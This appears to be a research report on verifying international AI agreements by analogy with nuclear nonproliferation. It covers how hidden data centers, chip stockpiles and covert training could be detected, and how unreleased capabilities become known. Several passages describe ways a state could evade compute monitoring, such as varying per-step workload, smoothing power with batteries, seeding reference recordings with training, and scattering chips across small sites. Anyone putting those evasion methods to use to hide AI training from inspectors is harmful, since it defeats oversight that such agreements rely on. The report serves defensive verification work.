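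The small centrifuge plant that Habib described would use 200 kilowatts, so the AI project would need roughly 3,000 to 5,000 times as much. Its electricity use would be closer to that of the old gaseous diffusion plants. Few military power sources produce nearly that much. The two reactors of a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier deliver about 190 megawatts to its propellers, and the project would need three to five times that.

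Analysts may not recognize a secret plant even if it has a large power supply. The transformers at Tarmiya, Iraq's enrichment plant, could have powered 100,000 H100s by Scher and Thiergart's figure, yet American analysts misjudged the building's purpose. But the hidden AI project would need five to eight times that much power, and analysts today at least know what a data center looks like.

### Grid data, heat and construction

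China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1,100 gigawatts. One more gigawatt would not stand out in national statistics, so analysts would need records for individual customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads. In the United States alone, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts.

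The bigger problem with grid data is access, because inspectors need the utility's cooperation. A government that hides an AI project can also withhold or falsify the utility's records, and a project that took its power directly from a dam might not appear in those records. Outsiders could still compare what a power station should be able to generate with the lines and substations that carry its power away, but they would first have to suspect that station.

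Heat is harder to falsify. The project would give off 13 to 26 times as much heat as a reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year. Releasing 1,050 megawatts of heat into a river that carries 1,000 cubic meters of water a second would warm the water by about 0.25 °C, two and a half times the rise that the Office of Technology Assessment considered detectable. But power stations and steelworks also release a lot of heat, so an analyst would have to notice that a warm site had no ordinary source of heat.

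Construction would give outsiders more time to notice the project. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. At that density, 500,000 would need about 100,000 square meters, or 18 times the area of North Korea's enrichment building at Kangson. If the builders put all of this underground in halls 5 meters high, they would have to dig out 500,000 cubic meters of rock, about 15 times the volume of the cavity that Kitov calculated for muffling a one-kiloton nuclear test. Satellites would probably photograph the work many times. However, China also digs many tunnels and builds many dams and data centers for ordinary purposes, and the images would not show which project was meant for secret AI work.

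### Smaller sites

A state could also split its chips among several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller. The last column of the table shows how many sites of each size would be needed to hold 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents per site | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
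| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 500 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 5,000 |

A cooling tower on a small building could be a clue to a hidden AI project, because few small buildings have one. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would lack this clue, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

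The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is thin and comes mainly from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that tries to recognize data centers automatically. In its test, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody had tried to hide the data centers in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

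### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would watch both chips and data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They doubt outsiders would find every secret data center, and developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would first locate existing chips through declarations and visits, and then make sure they stayed where they were.

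Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.75 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents to notice from the count alone that 500,000 were missing. Today's public records cover far less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent, have a known corporate owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster today, and is twice the size of the project in the scenario.

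A project of a given size also becomes easier to hide as the industry grows. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents is 2.5 percent of the world's total today and more than a quarter of the total inside China, so its disappearance would leave a large gap in the accounts. If the world had 200 million, an accounting error of a quarter of a percent would be enough to hide it. Past chip flows are already hard to reconstruct, and the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by more than twice the size of the hidden project.

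New chips are easier to follow, because inspectors can register each one at the factory. They could also watch SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, as well as TSMC and ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even for small numbers of chips, so the main risk is chips that a state set aside before the deal.

Suppliers' records would be less useful if the project bought everything domestically. Foreign intelligence agencies learned about Libya's centrifuges because Libya depended on Khan's network abroad. China makes its own transformers, cooling equipment and AI chips, and the government could keep the manufacturers quiet. But its chipmakers still rely on foreign memory, so unexplained purchases of it may be one of the better leads.

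### Distributed training

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange a lot of data. Each group of chips works on different examples and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The groups then average their adjustments before they take the next step. Suppose that the model has 100 billion weights and that each adjustment takes up two bytes. One full set is then 200 gigabytes, and a connection of 25 gigabits per second, faster than almost any home internet line, needs 64 seconds to send it. If the calculations for a step take 10 seconds, chips at different sites would spend most of their time waiting:

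64 ÷ (10 + 64) ≈ 86 percent

In distributed training, each site takes many steps on its own before it exchanges anything. With one exchange every 100 steps, the waiting time falls to

64 ÷ (1,000 + 64) ≈ 6 percent

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the same number of operations tends to produce a weaker model.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, described Streaming DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100. It also discussed INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites, which had 10 billion weights, about a fortieth as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Companies have good reasons to improve these methods even if they have nothing to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, more than any existing industrial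 site uses. Spreading a training run over several sites would make that much power easier to obtain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of a secret network of smaller clusters. The simulation revealed a loophole, and MIRI responded by adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on each unregistered cluster's memory. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and force a violator to use five times as many sites. Both figures are rough because the simulation extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

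If a state divided 500,000 H100-equivalents into groups of 16, it would need 31,250 sites. Each would draw about 21 kilowatts at Scher and Thiergart's rate, far too little to recognize from outside. But technicians would have to install and repair the machines at every site, and any of them could talk. Suppose that each site has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one comes to light that year is

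1 − 0.9999^31,250 ≈ 96 percent

Finding one site would not necessarily reveal the rest, since the operator could pass it off as an ordinary computer room. Inspectors would need evidence connecting it to the network. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay secret, given informants, inspections and a thorough initial count of chips. However, Iraq's nuclear program stayed mostly hidden despite its thousands of workers, which is a reason for some caution about relying on informants.

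### Combining the evidence

To verify an agreement on AI, inspectors must confirm that known data centers are used as declared and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme in the paper relies on special hardware inside the data centers, so it can work only where inspectors already know that a data center exists.

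Inspectors could combine several methods to find hidden projects, but many of these would fail for the same reasons. A tunnel hides the chips from ordinary cameras and much of their heat from thermal cameras. A government that controls the electricity records probably controls building permits and domestic suppliers too. The suspected state has less control over a chip count that starts at foreign factories, which is another argument for Scher and Thiergart's approach.

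### What a hidden project could achieve

The forecasters worry less about a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents than its size might suggest, because AI research in the scenario uses about half of the world's 200 million, 200 times as many as the project has. Alexander writes that the team expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate depends on slow progress in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the hidden chips could do after three years what 11 million H100-equivalents could do at the start. A secret project can copy new algorithms but not new chips, so the deal in the scenario restricts algorithmic progress and lets compute grow. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms.

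The danger also depends on how much compute everyone else has. In a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, a critic proposed dismantling the world's advanced chip factories instead. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under the original deal but might give it a real one in a world with few other chips. The critic thought that espionage had a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project, and that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. If so, a state that could not replace its hidden chips would lose most of them in about five years, while the forecasters think the project would need a decade or more.

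## Telling weapons work from civilian work in reactors and data centers

After outsiders find a secret site, they still have to work out what it is for. A reactor can do one or more of several things, including generating electricity, making isotopes for hospitals and producing plutonium for bombs. The United States knew about Israel's reactor at Dimona from 1960 but was unsure for years whether it was part of a weapons program. A reactor in Syria stayed hidden inside a plain building until 2007, and its purpose was still in dispute long after Israel bombed it. Data centers are harder to interpret than reactors because the same chips can be used to train models, serve customers and do military work.

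### Dimona

In October 1957 France agreed to help Israel build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, trace the first known American report of it to the summer of 1960, about two years after digging began. An Israeli oil executive had told an American businessman that French workers were building a power reactor there. In September the US ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was. His host, the Treasury official Addy Cohen, said it was a textile plant, an answer he recalled in 2015 having made up on the spot. The answer was not absurd, since there was a real textile plant near Dimona.

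Photographs soon disproved it. American and British military attachés took pictures in late 1960 that plainly show the reactor's dome. U-2 planes had photographed the site too, but according to Cohen and Burr, it is still unclear how much those pictures revealed and who received them.

American officials also had earlier clues. In April 1958 the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission told a US diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor, and American intelligence assumed he meant a small one that the United States was supplying. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which reactors fueled with natural uranium can use. The memorandum of that conversation did not reach senior officials until December 1960.

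Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told Israel's parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful purposes. This was harder to disprove than the textile story, because a civilian research reactor could look much the same as one meant for weapons. American intelligence had already concluded on 8 December that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose, but it could not determine whether Israel was building a reprocessing plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes one report from that month as the only known American one to state unequivocally that Israel was building such a plant. Later reports treated the question as open until the late 1960s.

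Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* reports that Israel put the reprocessing plant at Dimona underground, on six levels. A visitor could therefore examine the reactor thoroughly without learning about the plant. Cohen and Burr report that American scientists visited Dimona in 1961 and that inspectors found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965.

### Al Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli planes destroyed a large, plain building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The following April, American officials said it had contained a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. The building's outer walls and roof hid the shape of a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. It had no cooling tower, but pumps could have brought cooling water from the river.

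The appearance of the building at Al Kibar, Syria, did not reveal its purpose. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reproduces an account by the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, who started from the knowledge that North Korea and Syria had been cooperating since the late 1990s. By 2007 the United States also had photographs taken inside the building.

American officials were much less sure of the reactor's purpose than of its existence. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that they ruled out electricity generation because the site had no power lines or switching equipment, and they thought the reactor was poorly suited to research. But they had found no reprocessing plant, so they had only low confidence that it was for weapons. Siegfried Hecker, who later saw Yongbyon's centrifuges, thought the reactor's main purpose was most likely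 to make plutonium for bombs. The military analyst Anthony Cordesman argued that Syria could have built a reprocessing plant quickly, according to APA's *Syrian envoy says CIA fabricated evidence*.

Syria denied everything and pointed to the false American claims about Iraq. It allowed one IAEA visit, on 23 June 2008. By then, NTI reports, workers had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the ruins and put up a new building on top. Arms Control Wonk (2008) suggested that the reactor might have been smaller than Yongbyon's, which would explain the missing cooling tower and mean that it needed less fuel. In *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015), Robert Kelley of the Swedish institute SIPRI was still looking for clues in the site's water supply, and wrote only that the building was "presumably" a reactor.

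The IAEA returned in August 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, and concluded that Syria had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Yongbyon's core holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods could have filled a reactor of that size. This is evidence against a smaller reactor, unless Syria was storing a lot of spare fuel.

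Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that Grossi said the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons, but the case that Syria wanted it for weapons still depends largely on how poorly it suited any other use.

### Nuclear indicators of purpose

**Enrichment level** is evidence of purpose because most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. But some research and naval reactors use highly enriched uranium, so a state can claim that it needs the material for them. A low level is not very reassuring either. Suppose an operator makes 4 percent reactor fuel and later enriches it further. For each kilogram of 90 percent uranium, the work is

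natural uranium to 4 percent: about 143 separative work units

4 percent to 90 percent: about 50 separative work units

This assumes the waste from the first step contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and the waste from the second contains the same percentage as natural uranium. An operator with enough ordinary reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of the enrichment work.

**Early removal of fuel** suggests that the operator wants weapon-grade plutonium. The number of months in the reactor can mislead, since the plutonium's quality depends mainly on how much heat each tonne of fuel has produced. Yongbyon's fuel stayed in for about 790 days between 2013 and 2015. With the assumptions used earlier for its power and running time, the heat produced was

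low: 20 megawatts × (0.70 × 790 days) ÷ 50 tonnes ≈ 220 megawatt-days per tonne

high: 25 megawatts × (0.80 × 790 days) ÷ 50 tonnes ≈ 320 megawatt-days per tonne

A modern power reactor gets around 45,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel. The Yongbyon reactor could keep its fuel for more than two years and still make weapon-grade plutonium, but a power company may remove fuel early because it leaks.

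A large reactor without power lines is unlikely to be a power station, but it may be a research reactor, which doesn't need them, or a power station whose lines haven't been installed yet. Having power lines is weak evidence that a reactor is purely civilian, since the nuclear power station in Siberia that Soviet delegates announced in 1958 also made plutonium.

**A reprocessing plant** is stronger evidence of a weapons program, because plutonium must be separated from spent fuel before a state can use it in a bomb. However, France and Japan have built such plants to recycle fuel from power reactors. Failing to find a plant is weak evidence that a state has no weapons program, since the state could have buried it, as Israel did, or could build one later.

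**Unusual security** shows that a site matters to the government, but many conventional military sites matter to it too. Tarmiya had no conspicuous fences or air defenses. The site at Baotou was heavily guarded but did not contain the reactor that American analysts thought they saw.

A state's response to inspections can be a further clue. In 1956 Israel asked the United States for heavy water for a 10-megawatt reactor. Such a reactor could make plutonium, and Israel dropped the request when it became clear that Washington would therefore insist on strict safeguards. But states also refuse inspections to protect commercial or military secrets, so analysts have to compare how well each explanation fits all the evidence, which the CIA failed to do with Iraq's aluminum tubes.

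### Is it AI?

Cooling density is the most useful outward sign that a building holds AI chips, as the differences between the roofs at Huawei's Horinger campus showed. But it can also lead to cryptocurrency mines being mistaken for AI data centers, because they too use a lot of power in a small space. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a theoretical course project from 2024, Cankaya argues that an operator may be able to mask the cooling, the power supply or the network, but would find it harder to mask all three. Even a correct identification doesn't show what the chips are used for, because AI is a very broad category that includes the software that recommends videos on TikTok.

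### Is it training?

Network layout might help distinguish training from inference because the two move different amounts of data between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that developers train large models on thousands of closely linked chips, while efficient inference needs dozens to the low hundreds. Each group of chips doing inference barely needs to communicate with the others.

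In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, the chips exchange 200 gigabytes after every ten-second training step, or 20 gigabytes per second. A group of chips that generates 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, at four bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes per second, or 50,000 times less. If distributed training exchanges data once every 100 steps, the difference shrinks to a factor of 500.

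Inspectors would have to measure this traffic inside the data center, because training and inference can use the same type of network equipment. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes how ByteDance uses RDMA, which lets one computer quickly access another's memory, for both training and inference. One of its inference services, which recommends content in the Toutiao news app, runs on more than 400 servers.

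Inspectors could also monitor the traffic between a data center and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic.

Power use over time might also help distinguish training from inference. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) predicts that inference sites will be smaller and more scattered than training campuses, with demand that follows users' daily routines. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of the power capacity to spare and inference left about 21 percent. But a company can make the daily cycle much less visible by filling quiet hours with inference that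 nobody is waiting for, such as processing a large archive.

Several experiments in 2026 tested finer measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that read nine of the chips' built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but was only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the hardest disguised work. An operator who controls the chips could also falsify the readings, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

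A separate sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They recognized training mainly by the step that updates the model's weights, which draws less power because it is limited by memory speed. Attempts to disguise training slowed it and mostly failed, although one disguise often worked until the researchers added a special rule for it.

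Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. An inspector using this method doesn't have to anticipate every disguise, but does need reference recordings that cover all permitted activity and nothing else. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for almost all of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice. Mixing training into the reference recordings was more dangerous, because adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work made one hidden run undetectable without any extra false alarms to warn the inspector.

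These experiments measured individual chips or servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole data center. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange data, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. The paper's software follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second.

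| Source | Measurement | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in chip readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 98.2 percent accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One H200; models with 4 to 21 billion weights | 97 percent accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | One H200; models with 168 million weights | Flagged at least 99.9 percent of training samples |
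| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data center | Simulation only | Detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with 1 percent false alarms |

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most chips are doing other work. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were secretly used for training, it would flag about 989 of them and 3,029 of the others, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by looking for many linked chips that are flagged together.

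The data center meter checks each five-minute period for training. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, it would raise about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the results over a whole day. The most effective disguise they tested was varying the amount of work in each step. This hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but they still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 percent more compute.

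An operator could instead install batteries that smooth out the power swings. Some inference, such as processing large batches of prompts, also has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm. The meter is much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

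All these methods need a sensor at the site or access to the chips' own readings, so satellites cannot replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to chip security features, on-site sensors and human sources.

### Is it military or dangerous?

An inspector who knows that a data center is training a model still does not know what the model is for. A company can train a customer service model with the same chips and methods that an army uses to train a model to select targets. A general model may not have a single purpose, because an army can use a copy of a model that its developer trained for the public. AI therefore has no close equivalent of reprocessing, a separate physical step that most civilian nuclear programs do without.

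Who owns a data center is weak evidence of whether its work is military, because commercial cloud companies can serve armed forces, and a defense ministry may use its own chips for payroll or weather forecasts. Tight security can also mislead, because commercial developers have good reason to guard their model weights closely.

Knowing whether an AI model is military or civilian also doesn't establish how dangerous it is. A military model that schedules truck repairs may be harmless, while a civilian biology model could help someone make a virus. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can verify that a developer stayed below a compute limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. To judge the danger, inspectors would need to know which models, data and code the developer used, and to test what the trained model can do.

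The same difficulty affects export controls. Baker and colleagues note that American restrictions on advanced chips affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. They suggest that the United States could replace some blanket bans with checks on how buyers use their chips. But a buyer could train a general-purpose model for civilian customers, pass every check on the training, and later give the army a copy.

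## AI has no test explosion: how a new capability becomes known

Governments that build nuclear bombs usually test them, and then anyone with the right sensors learns that the bombs work. To find out what an AI model can do, someone has to run it, and its developer can choose not to share it.

Outsiders can learn of a nuclear test whether or not the tester wants them to, as the United States did with Joe-1. A test is also hard to fake with ordinary explosives, and seismometers can time it to within seconds.

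A successful test also marks a threshold, because a chain reaction either grows or dies out. If each fission causes 0.9 further fissions on average, one fission leads to about ten in all, and the reaction stops. If each fission causes two more, the number doubles every generation. After about 81 generations, which take less than a millionth of a second, the reaction could in principle have split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235.

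### Bombs that nobody tested first

The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having tested the design. The bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Its designers were confident it would work, and they had no uranium to spare for a test. The explosion in New Mexico three weeks earlier had tested the more complicated plutonium bomb. Plutonium does not work in a gun design because some of its isotopes give off stray neutrons, which would start the reaction before the pieces fully came together.

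South Africa built six gun-type bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told the world about them in 1993. In 1977 a Soviet satellite had photographed a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert. Foreign governments pressed it to abandon the test, and it did, but it went on to build the bombs.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although most outside experts believe it has had them since the late 1960s. Apart from a disputed flash in 1979, there is no sign that it has tested one. Outsiders estimate its arsenal largely from the plutonium the Dimona reactor could have made and from what a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, told a British newspaper in 1986.

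The absence of a test is therefore weak evidence that a state has no bomb. But all three countries needed fissile material, which outsiders could look for instead. An AI developer needs chips, but it can use the same chips for a weak model or a strong one.

### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

The closest thing to a test explosion in AI is a public release. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. According to FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025), DeepSeek claimed that R1 compared well with leading Western models but had cost much less to develop. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so outsiders could check its abilities but not its cost, because weights contain no record of the chips and experiments used to develop a model.

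It is hard to say exactly when the outside world found out. DeepSeek had released V3, the model R1 is based on, in December. Stock markets did not react until 27 January, a week after R1's release, when Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, as Mok notes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

The opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them. It argues that there had been signs since 2023, when Chinese media wrote glowing profiles of DeepSeek that mentioned its ambitions and its "massive" 1,950-square-meter office. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, also offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to help pay for compute.

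These signs look clearer in hindsight than they could have at the time. Many software companies have an office that size, and the subsidy was open to other developers too. SemiAnalysis's earlier technical articles about DeepSeek were a better lead. Some Pentagon employees had also reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the fall of 2024. American intelligence agencies may have known more than they have made public, but any warnings they gave did not prepare the officials who were surprised.

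### The unit distance proof, May 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better for large n, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In precise terms, he expected the number of pairs to grow more slowly than

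n^(1+δ)

for every fixed δ greater than zero.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 grows without limit, but it reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10²¹ points.

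Anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of one such proof, which they had verified themselves. They could not verify in the same way how the original was produced. They write that an internal model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used OpenAI's Codex tool to improve the presentation. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output.

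The model had produced the proof about two weeks before the announcement. OpenAI did not name the model or say when its training had finished. If the company had kept quiet, outsiders would have had almost nothing to detect. The model wrote hundreds of pages of reasoning, but the group of chips in the earlier inference example, which generates 100,000 tokens per second, produces that much text in a few seconds. Even thousands of attempts would not have stood out in a large data center's power use.

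The proof does not mark a clear threshold either. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program coordinated many copies of the model and carried their partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. Without internet access, the system arrived at the proof's central idea after 15 rounds. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have helped them set up the problem. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can get much more out of a model by changing the software around it, without a new training run that outsiders could detect.

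Mathematicians had also mostly tried to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped write the companion paper, told Scientific American that the experts who examined the proof could have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The model may therefore have succeeded partly because it searched where few people had. But luck alone does not explain OpenAI's later results well. On 1 August the company announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model called Astra, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

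### Signs of an unreleased model

Developers have often had a model for weeks or months before outsiders learned what it could do.

| Model | How outsiders learned of its abilities | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Public release | About 7 months after the main stage of training |
| OpenAI's o1 | Public release | About 10 months after an early version existed |
| OpenAI's unit distance model | Company announcement | About 2 weeks after the proof |
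| Anthropic's Claude Mythos | Leaked draft, then published test scores | Scores came about 1 month after internal use began |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Company risk report | Unknown |

The delays for GPT-4, o1 and Mythos come from *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck, who writes for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is currently about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But Buck already talks to people at these companies all the time, so a foreign analyst without such contacts could be further behind.

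Anthropic revealed Mythos by accident when it left a draft announcement and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. According to the draft, training was complete and the model scored far higher than its predecessor on tests of programming, reasoning and hacking. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed, and 12 days later it published detailed results in its *System Card* (2026). A leak like this is good evidence that a model exists, but a draft announcement is marketing and cannot replace a measurement of the model's capabilities. Analysts also cannot count on similar accidental leaks from other companies.

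Rumors are much more common and much less reliable. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how posts by a few well-known leakers spread and grow on social media. After one post by an OpenAI employee, some people used numerology to guess the release date of the company's next model. A government could also plant rumors to make a project look stronger or weaker than it is.

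Developers sometimes test a new model in public without revealing who made it. On 11 March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Users could measure what it could do, but many wrongly guessed that DeepSeek had made it. The model's size and the amount of text it could handle matched reports about DeepSeek's next model, V4, and its training data seemed to end in the same month as that of DeepSeek's chatbot. A week later the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that the model was its own, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

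ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that China could hide a leading model more easily than it once hid mines and factories, because so many companies are training and running AI for ordinary purposes. It suggests that people may be harder to hide, because China's star AI researchers are a small, closely connected group. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar sign in nuclear research. American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This sign is weaker in AI because companies already keep research secret for commercial reasons and researchers often change jobs.

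Companies also have to tell some regulators about models they use only internally. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). But neither California's law nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what developers must disclose about these models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company may be able to avoid some obligations by treating an internal system as research. The reports to regulators are confidential, so a foreign government would not normally receive them.

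Companies may disclose less in the future. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. One participant predicted that companies would sell smaller models trained to imitate a stronger, unreleased one. Anthropic already uses its Model 2 heavily for its own programming and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

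### Why there is no clear threshold

Developers usually measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. No physical event like a chain reaction marks the difference between a score of 60 percent and one of 65, so someone has to decide which score counts as a dangerous ability.

The result also depends on how much computation the model may use. Suppose that a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a certain problem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is

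one attempt: 2 percent

100 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

If a correct answer is easy to recognize, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't, a developer with enough chips can run a model many times and reliably get a success, even if most attempts fail. An evaluator who allowed the same model only one attempt would probably conclude that it could not do the task.

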